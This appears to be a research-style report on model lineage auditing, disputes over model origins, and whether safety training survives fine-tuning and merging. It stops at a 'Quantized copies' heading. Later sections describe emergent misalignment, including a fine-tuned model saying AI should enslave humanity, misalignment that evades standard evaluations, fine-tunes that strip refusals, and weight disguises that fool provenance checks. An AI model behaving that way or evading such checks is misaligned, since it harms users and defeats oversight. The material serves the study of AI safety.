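For each task, TRACE calculates how much higher a log-probability one model assigns to the task's examples than another does, averaged over tokens and examples. Suppose that in the toy family A was trained on mathematics, B was then trained on translation, and C was trained on summarising, and that each round of training raised the average log-probability for its task by 1. The table compares B with each of its possible parents.

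| Possible parent of B | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the true parent differs from B on a single task. The score rewards this pattern:

score = largest increase − the larger of (second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease)

The score also depends on which model is proposed as the parent. If B is the proposed parent of A, the only change is a fall of 1 in translation, so the score is −1. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

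Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks. Most trees had seven models, so a random guess would find the right parent about 17% of the time. They also tested TRACE-Set, a simpler variant that infers the set of tasks each model has learned and looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer. For comparison, they used a black-box method that joins the models whose outputs agree most often. They gave every method the identity of the root model.

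| Share of parents identified | With the training examples | With other examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every model assigned to the root | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Agreement between outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| TRACE | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |

TRACE clearly beats the black-box method only if the auditor has the actual training examples. A company that outsourced the fine-tuning and supplied the data would have them, but someone investigating a stranger's model usually would not. Without them, TRACE's lead of 0.05 is small compared with the variation between trees and could be due to chance. On one further tree, whose models were fine-tuned in full instead of with adapters, and without the training examples, the black-box method of comparing outputs found 87% of parents and TRACE found 50%.

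TRACE detects memory of particular examples more than skill at a task. The expected increase for tasks that a model's ancestors had learned appeared in 92% of cases with the training examples, but in only 46% with other examples of the same tasks.

The auditor also needs every intermediate model and a complete list of the tasks used anywhere in the family. If A were missing from the toy family, B's best score would be 0 instead of 1. An auditor could treat this low score as a warning, but the algorithm would still assign B a parent. TRACE also excludes merges.

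When the weights were available, simply joining the closest models recovered every link in these trees, but not which of the two linked models was the parent. Anyone who can download the models therefore has little reason to use TRACE to find the links.

### Working from answers alone

Directly comparing two models' outputs is not a reliable test of ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did. An auditor needs to know how much agreement to expect by chance between unrelated models.

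*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses control models to estimate how often a model agrees with models it wasn't derived from. The controls are comparable to the suspected parent but known not to be ancestors of the tested model. The test gives all the models the same random prompts and records only the next token each one produces, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". It identifies the suspected parent as an ancestor only if that model agrees with the tested model significantly more often than every control does.

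For example, suppose the suspected parent gives the same token as the tested model on 40% of 3,000 prompts, and the best control does so on 30%. The gap of 10 percentage points is about eight times the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test becomes stricter as the number of controls grows. With ten controls, the clearest comparison must have a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05.

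Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models of one to four billion weights and the other with 383 smaller ones. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of all true parents. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second, so no method that picks the most similar model could have done much better. They reached similar accuracy with 500 prompts by selecting ones on which the candidates disagree.

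Li and colleagues later ran the test on their own language models. Its figures work out to 146 of 160 true pairs found and one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With four controls chosen at random, the share of accusations that were correct fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two programming models agree with each other more than either does with a general chatbot, so general-purpose controls make them look related. Adding prompts did not solve this, because the test began to pick up real similarities between unrelated models, and its precision fell slightly.

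The test also does not determine which of two related models came from the other. It picks the tested model's parent from a list of candidates that are assumed to be base models. If the list included one of the tested model's own children, the test could easily identify that child as the parent.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model, but requires the source model's token probabilities to choose its questions. This suits a developer checking whether someone else's service runs on the developer's model. The test also checks only a single pair of models, and *Stemma* counts a pair as related regardless of which model came first.

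Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, draw whole family trees from outputs, using a method from population genetics. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. For every model they collect 32 continuations of each of 128 prompts, 4,096 in total, and estimate how often each continuation occurs. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

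where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of the same continuation in the two models, and each sum covers all prompts and continuations. A standard algorithm from biology then turns the similarities into a branching diagram.

PhyloLM mostly grouped 111 open models and 45 closed ones into their known families. It is not designed to recover parent links, and Yax and colleagues do not report what share of them it recovers. Its algorithm comes from biology, where common ancestors are usually extinct, so it places every model at the tip of a branch. Mistral 7B therefore appears beside its own fine-tunes instead of above them. In a test on five Mistral descendants, with the intermediate models left out, the tree had the right shape. Its root was also correct with prompts about mathematics, but in the wrong place with prompts about programming.

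Some of the groups reflect shared training data instead of shared weights. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models came out close together, although different organisations had trained them from scratch. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Distillation should cause the same confusion, so only a comparison of weights can reliably show whether a model was built from another model's weights or trained on its outputs. Commercial chat services also add hidden text to every prompt, so two models may receive different prompts even when the user sends both the same question. Yax and colleagues analysed those models separately for this reason.

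### Disguised weights and false claims

An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing what it computes, which makes the simplest comparisons less reliable. In one of Thakur and Khoury's tests, ordinary cosine similarity scored a related pair of models above an unrelated pair 100% of the time before the rearrangement and 80% of the time after. Their own score did not change, because it multiplies the matrices together, which cancels out the rearrangement.

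Zhu and colleagues have a second version of their test for the same purpose. In Llama and similar models, each hidden neuron has two separate sets of incoming weights. The test pairs up the neurons of two models twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering the neurons affects both pairings equally, so they still agree. They also still agreed when the team replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. The result is no longer an exact probability, but it behaved like one across 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test also works on models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used as the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B and 1B.

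Neither method can see through every disguise. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury altered a model to lower its score. Lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced the network's performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. The performance loss for a large language model is unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir combine several measurements so that an uploader would have to defeat all of them at once, but they don't claim to catch every attempt. The black-box tests are probably easier to evade, because their designers assumed that nobody would alter a model's answers to escape detection.

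The opposite deception is to claim a false parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who wants credit for a successful model and presents a close relative, such as its grandparent, as its parent. A test of relatedness would support the claim because the two models are related.

One method checks whether the change in weights between the supposed parent and child matches the change in their knowledge. It creates a third model by adding the difference between the two models' weights to the weights the parent had before training, then runs all three models on the same test inputs. If the child was derived from the parent, the knowledge that the child lost or altered should show up in the third model's responses.

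The parent's owner has to supply the parent's starting weights and suitable test inputs, so this method suits a formal investigation better than a survey of a model hub. Shang and colleagues describe the match as a necessary condition for parentage, so a clear mismatch is evidence against a claim of parentage, but a match does not prove it.

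## What happened when a model's claimed origin was disputed?

Disputes over a model's origin have mostly ended when a developer showed its training records or admitted what it had done. Two of the best-known disputes began with statistics computed from model weights, but these weren't enough to settle either case because unrelated models can also score highly on the measures the accusers used.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

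On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that it had trained on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many parallel blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen2.5-14B has no such blocks. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei "upcycled" the Qwen model by copying its weights into the larger layout and then training further.

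Their evidence comes from the attention matrices, four tables of weights in each layer that let the model relate one token to another. For each matrix they calculate a single number:

σ_l = standard deviation of all the weights in the matrix at layer l

A model with 48 layers therefore yields a list of 48 numbers for each of the four kinds of matrix. The team rescales each list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlates the lists of two models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations between 0.867 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

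This is weak evidence of copying. The method reduces the millions of weights in each layer to one number, their spread, and compares only how that number changes with depth. Suppose the spreads are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one five-layer model and 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 in another. Their correlation is 0.99, although all they have in common is that both rise. Independently trained models with similar architectures could easily share such a trend.

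The paper's baseline adds to the doubt, because 0.927 is not far above the scores of up to 0.9 for pairs of models within the Qwen family. Most of those models differ in size, so they are not simply fine-tunes of each other. Twelve models also form 66 pairs, and the highest of 66 scores will tend to look exceptional.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on documented derivatives, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. The derivatives kept their parents' patterns. This suggests that the method can recognise related models, but it doesn't rule out matches between unrelated ones. The team also treats Pangu's similarity to Qwen as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training, since Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. That argument assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

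Both models' weights were public, so anyone could have run a better test by matching their individual neurons, as Zhu and colleagues do. A clear match would have been very strong evidence of a shared origin. Finding no match would have been less conclusive, because 13 trillion tokens of training might have obscured one. That is about 17 times the further training received by Llemma, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested.

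The accusers also found a line in Huawei's published code that credited the copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). This is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but only weak evidence that it reused the weights, because a developer can use someone else's code to train a model from random weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July, denying that it had trained Pangu from another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies* (2025). The lab acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code, which it called common practice, and said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

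The dispute ended without a finding, and no neutral body was responsible for deciding it. Huawei denied the allegation but did not show that it was false. If Huawei did start from random weights, its early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) would have been much stronger evidence than anything either side said in public.

### Solar Open and the normalisation layers

Six months later, a similar accusation arose in South Korea, where a company could have lost its place in a government programme. The Independent AI Foundation Model project gives competing teams chips and data and eliminates some teams in each round. According to Digital Today, the project's guidance required a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, and excluded fine-tunes of foreign models.

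One of the five teams was Upstage, which had entered a 100-billion-weight model called Solar Open 100B. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko's main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' normalisation layers, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports.

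Normalisation layers keep the signals inside a network within a steady range. In both models, each of these layers has 4,096 scale weights, one per channel. These weights usually start at 1 and stay positive. Ko had compared the two models' weights by cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers if the numbers in each list are close to that list's average.

A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the scale weights in one model are (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and those in another are (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2). Knowing whether a weight is high in one model is no help in guessing whether it is high in the other. But the cosine is

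4.00 / 4.16 = 0.96

Subtracting their average, 1, from the weights leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), whose cosine is 0. This cosine is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the two patterns match.

The accuser's company, Sionic AI, later published this correction in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The analysis compares the two models with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model, and with INTELLECT-3, a documented fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. The table gives the results for the layer with the highest cosine in each pair.

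| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By this measure, Solar Open is no closer to GLM than Microsoft's model is. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for layers in different positions, so the high values hardly depended on which layers were compared. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, layers in the same position should have matched much better than layers in different positions.

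Sionic AI found that training had changed over 90% of the normalisation scale weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers. This ruled out a trivial explanation for the model's perfect score, that its developers had frozen the normalisation layers during fine-tuning, as some do.

The low correlation rules out an ordinary fine-tune fairly convincingly, but it doesn't prove independence. A model that received much more additional training than INTELLECT-3 might drift further from its parent. The comparison also covers only about 190,000 of 100 billion weights. Sionic AI accepts that these layers alone cannot settle the question and recommends methods that examine the rest of the model.

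### What Upstage showed in public

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded by presenting the model's training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government in Seoul, with some 2,000 more watching online, according to Digital Today. Ko apologised the next day, explaining that the claim had been made public before Sionic AI had finished checking it.

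Training records are strong evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch, because a model with random weights initially predicts about as well as chance. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Solar Open has a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, so a random start should give a loss of about ln(196,000) = 12.2. Training that starts from a finished model normally begins with a far lower loss. If the developer has replaced the vocabulary, the loss may start high, but it should then fall unusually fast.

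A convincing set of checkpoints is harder to fake than a log, because each checkpoint is a working model that others can run and compare with the checkpoints before and after it, and with the alleged parent. But the event on 2 January was a presentation by the accused company, not an independent audit, and how persuasive it was depended partly on how much the attendees could examine.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim pointed out that the disputed layers make up about 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because the size of the disputed part isn't evidence of whether the rest is different.

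Kim also argued that Solar Open's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, shares only 41% of its vocabulary with GLM's. The shared tokens, about 80,000, make up 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of roughly 150,000. Low overlap does not rule out derivation, because a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep most of its weights. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had done this with Pangu, whose tokenizer differs from Qwen's.

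### Naver's borrowed vision encoder

Another Korean team, Naver Cloud, had a model called HyperCLOVA X 32B Think that works with images as well as text. Its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model, came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The dispute was mainly about whether the programme's rules allowed this, not about where the weights had come from.

On 15 January, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that Naver's use of borrowed weights did not meet the requirements of South Korea's sovereign AI programme. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that teams could use open-source designs but had to train their models themselves from newly initialised weights. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a transcript of the briefing, shows that the ministry relied on Naver's own technical report, which disclosed the borrowed weights.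 The ministry eliminated Naver even though it had passed the benchmark tests. It eliminated another team, NC AI, for its scores.

Ryu said that Naver had used the encoders "in a frozen state", without updating their weights. But the HyperCLOVA X Team's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) states that the vision encoder remained unfrozen throughout training, so that it could learn Korean text and landmarks. Ryu also mentioned an audio encoder, which the design in that report does not include, so the ministry may have been referring to another document or another Naver model.

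The discrepancy matters less than it seems, because a frozen copy of Alibaba's encoder and an unfrozen fine-tune of it both contain inherited weights. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes Ryu as requiring teams to clear the weights completely before retraining, and neither version would meet that condition.

Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry did not consider this explanation because Naver gave it after the evaluation had begun. The borrowed part probably was small, since a vision encoder that Naver built later has 637 million weights, which would be about 2% of a 32-billion-weight model. But the rule was about where the weights came from and made no exception for small components.

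The rule also did not cover other kinds of dependence. Naver's report describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model to judge the quality of Korean documents and select training data. This influenced the finished model without putting any of Qwen's weights into it, and the ministry's published reasons did not mention it.

Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research all advanced. Expert reviewers had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited other people's work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not as a sign that either had reused weights. Upstage had already corrected a licence notice in its published code.

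### Is training from scratch the right test?

Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University questioned the rule itself, arguing that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently, which an openly licensed foreign component can provide. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, because the government wanted a model for critical infrastructure that carried no risk of technological dependence.

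Their disagreement is partly about which risk matters. A company that has downloaded an encoder under a permissive licence can keep running it whatever Alibaba does next. But the company has not shown that it could build a replacement, and it may not know what data the encoder was trained on.

Naver declined to reapply but built a replacement, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, which it released in June 2026. It trained this vision encoder from random weights on Korean and English images and captions. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) promotes the encoder for military and other sensitive uses, where customers want to know exactly what a model was built from.

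In the second round, in August 2026, reviewers checked whether teams met the minimum technical, policy and ethical standards of independence required to stay in. Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first round, earned high marks for designing its own architecture and tokenizer. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that Motif also had the best score of the four teams on a major international benchmark but was still eliminated, mainly because users found its model less practical.

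The same article shows how hard it is to combine independence with the programme's other goal of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Motif scored 47 on that benchmark, while the government calculated that the goal required more than 57. Starting from a strong foreign model would probably have narrowed the gap, but the programme existed partly to avoid relying on foreign models.

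### Cursor's Composer 2

In the next dispute, outsiders had no access to the model's weights. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Its announcement did not mention that the model was a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a local server, read an outgoing request and found this identifier:

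`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, `k2p5` evidently means K2.5, and `rl` is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. The label could have been out of date or misleading, but Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the link to K2.5 the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model.

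Moonshot's response removed most of the remaining doubt. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. The two companies had no obvious reason to invent the same story, and Cursor's admission was against its own interest because it had presented Composer 2 as its own achievement.

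Robinson added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to produce the final model, and Cursor's training accounted for the rest. This may well be a fair measure of Cursor's contribution, but the final model is still derived from the base.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later described how Cursor built the model. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after testing candidates on their knowledge of code and their ability to predict Cursor's own codebase. It then trained the model further on data that was mostly code, and finally updated all the weights through reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

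Luck played a large part in the discovery. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and the company soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. If the model's identifier had been neutral, outsiders would have had to compare its answers with those of Kimi K2.5 and suitable control models, a method that is much less certain after so much specialised training. Other American products may have similar origins, since Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are now building on Chinese open models.

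### Kimi K3 and the problem of proving distillation

In July 2026, a senior White House official alleged that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The dispute was over whether Moonshot had used distillation to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers said there was no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

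China's commerce ministry responded that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI made its own allegation that Moonshot had engaged in wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Comparing weights cannot settle a dispute over distillation, because distillation does not copy weights. Similar answers are ambiguous evidence too, since a model can pick up another model's phrasing by training on text that users have posted online.

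The American companies and Moonshot probably each hold part of the best evidence. The American companies' records of which accounts sent them queries, how many and when, could show that someone collected answers on a large scale. Only Moonshot's records of its training data could show whether those answers went into Kimi K3. Upstage could clear its name by opening its own files, but in this dispute neither side has all the evidence, and both have commercial reasons to keep their records private.

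## Does a base model's safety training survive fine-tuning and merging?

Safety training usually survives fine-tuning only in part. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, although the loss ranges from none of them to most of them, and a few fine-tuned models are safer than the models they were derived from. Merging safe models mostly produces a safe model, but including one unsafe model can make the result unsafe. It seems harder to teach a model knowledge it never acquired in pre-training than to remove its refusals.

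### Why later training can undo refusals

A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to decline dangerous requests, to answer in an even tone, and to keep doing both when a user insists or disguises the request. This is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so a developer who fine-tunes the chat model adds a second change to the pre-trained weights:

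θ_child = θ_pre-trained + Δ_safety + Δ_task

The second round of training only makes the answers in the new data more probable. If that data contains no dangerous requests, the model's training score doesn't depend on whether it still refuses them, so nothing prevents Δ_task from cancelling part of Δ_safety.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggests two ways fine-tuning could weaken safety training. The model may forget its earlier training, or examples in which the assistant always complies may shift it from caution towards helpfulness. A more specific theory is that refusals depend on a few patterns in the weights, which training on a broad task easily overwrites. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for this theory but notes that other researchers could not cleanly separate the changes behind safety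 from those behind ability.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's share to about 20%, still nearly four times its original rate.

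Newer models have the same problem. Seth and colleagues trained adapters for four of them on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
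| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on mathematics did little harm, but training on code cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78% to 14% while hardly affecting Qwen3's. Knowing the parent or the subject of the training data is therefore not enough to predict the result. The averages also conceal large differences between tests. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of requests on one test and 22.1% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences mean little.

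In other 2026 experiments, fine-tuning also made models less safe, but the size of the effect varied. In *HyperSafe* (2026), adapter training raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families, the average success rate of attacks rose only from 32.2% to 39.9%.

These papers all present a remedy, so their experiments may favour conditions in which the damage is easy to see. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of training adapters and similar small add-ons, and found that safety rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the method and the base model. Only Gemma models became significantly less safe on average.

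### Fine-tunes that other people have published

Fine-tunes made in a laboratory may not resemble the models people upload, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared models published on Hugging Face with the chat models in their families. In the Llama 3.2 1B family, eight models averaged 4.9 points lower than Meta's chat version on safety and 4.8 points lower on resisting misuse for cyberattacks.

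These averages overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because one of the eight models is the pre-trained Llama 3.2 1B, the chat version's parent. Without it, the average losses shrink to 3.1 points on safety and 0.6 on cyber misuse. Another of the eight, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored almost as low as the pre-trained model on both measures and on general knowledge. Its makers may have started from the pre-trained model, in which case it never had Meta's safety training to lose, and comparing it with the chat version would not show what fine-tuning did.

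Six of the seven remaining models were less safe than the chat version, most by a few points, and the seventh, Vikhr-Instruct, was 6.2 points safer. Han and Takahashi found no average loss of safety in the Qwen3 1.7B family. However, a Llama derivative whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. Either the measure is not very sensitive, or a model this small has few refusals to lose. The sample also favours well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most.

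Results for published medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several with their base models. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for Google's MedGemma depended on its size. Developers can evidently specialise a model without making it less safe, but they can't assume this will happen by default.

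### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. It said that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

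*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments that trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model picks up an intention behind the examples, such as deceiving the user, and applies it elsewhere, but researchers still disagree about this.

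The 20% figure depends heavily on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing the answers, because they found the answers interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted the model as misaligned only if the insecure-code version was significantly worse. This comparison separates emergent misalignment from the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run, and seven in neither.

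The two consistently affected models were among the largest, with over 200 billion weights. But Betley and colleagues had also found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so a model does not have to be that large to be affected.

The effect tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. A developer who trains for less time may get a safer model from the same parent model and data.

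Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tune had used up:

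shift = (r_child − r_parent) / (1 − r_parent)

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a parent model shows it in 20% of answers and its child in 60%, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had shifts of about 0.2, Gemma-4-31B had 0.079, and Qwen3.8-27B had 0.001. The shift had no clear relation to model size. This does not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's result for models above 200 billion weights, because the largest of these models has 70 billion. In both studies, insecure code alone had little effect on smaller models. Across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, it produced on average no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but it increased discrimination.

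The best and worst results both need some caution. Ministral also became less capable, which may have inflated its score. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its parent may be resistant to misalignment, or the training may have changed too little of the model to have much effect. A full fine-tune would help show which.

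A standard safety test can also miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. A DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained this way looked aligned in the usual evaluation but gave misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding. These answers were more frequent when the training data contained a larger amount of insecure code.

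### Merging safe and unsafe models

A merge takes weights from all its parents, including any that have lost their safety training. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) describes how one unsafe parent can make the merged model unsafe. Averaging the parents' weights helps explain this effect.

Suppose safety training adds a change s to the pre-trained weights θ. One fine-tune has kept that change and has weights θ + s + a, where a is what it learned for its own task. Another has lost it and has weights θ + b. Their average is

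θ + ½s + ½a + ½b

so the merge keeps only half of the safety change. If the second model's makers had trained it to comply with everything, b could include a push in the opposite direction from s, and the average could cancel the safety change altogether. But if both parents have kept s, the average contains all of it.

A merged model's behaviour doesn't change in exact proportion to the mix of weights. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results from averaging the weights of two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own pre-trained version. As the pre-trained share rose, scores on a test of toxic output worsened and then levelled off near the pre-trained model's score, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper argues that such merges create no new risk, since anyone can already download the pre-trained model. That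 is reasonable for a chat model merged with its own base, but it doesn't cover a merge with a third model that someone has trained to comply with harmful requests.

Merging safe models usually produces a safe model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested merges of all ten pairings of five task-specific models, and the merges complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. However, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that merging models that each pass safety tests can still produce an unsafe one.

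Merging can also restore some of the safety behavior that fine-tuning removed. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then applied SafeMERGE, a method that blends in weights from a safety-trained model layer by layer, according to how well each layer still matches the safety training. The merge took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss, with no drop in medical accuracy.

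The strength of the correction matters. In a separate run, adding a safety change at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its accuracy on medical questions from about half to 20.7%. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a cautious merge may leave the safety problem in place and an aggressive one can damage the model's fluency.

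### Quantized copies

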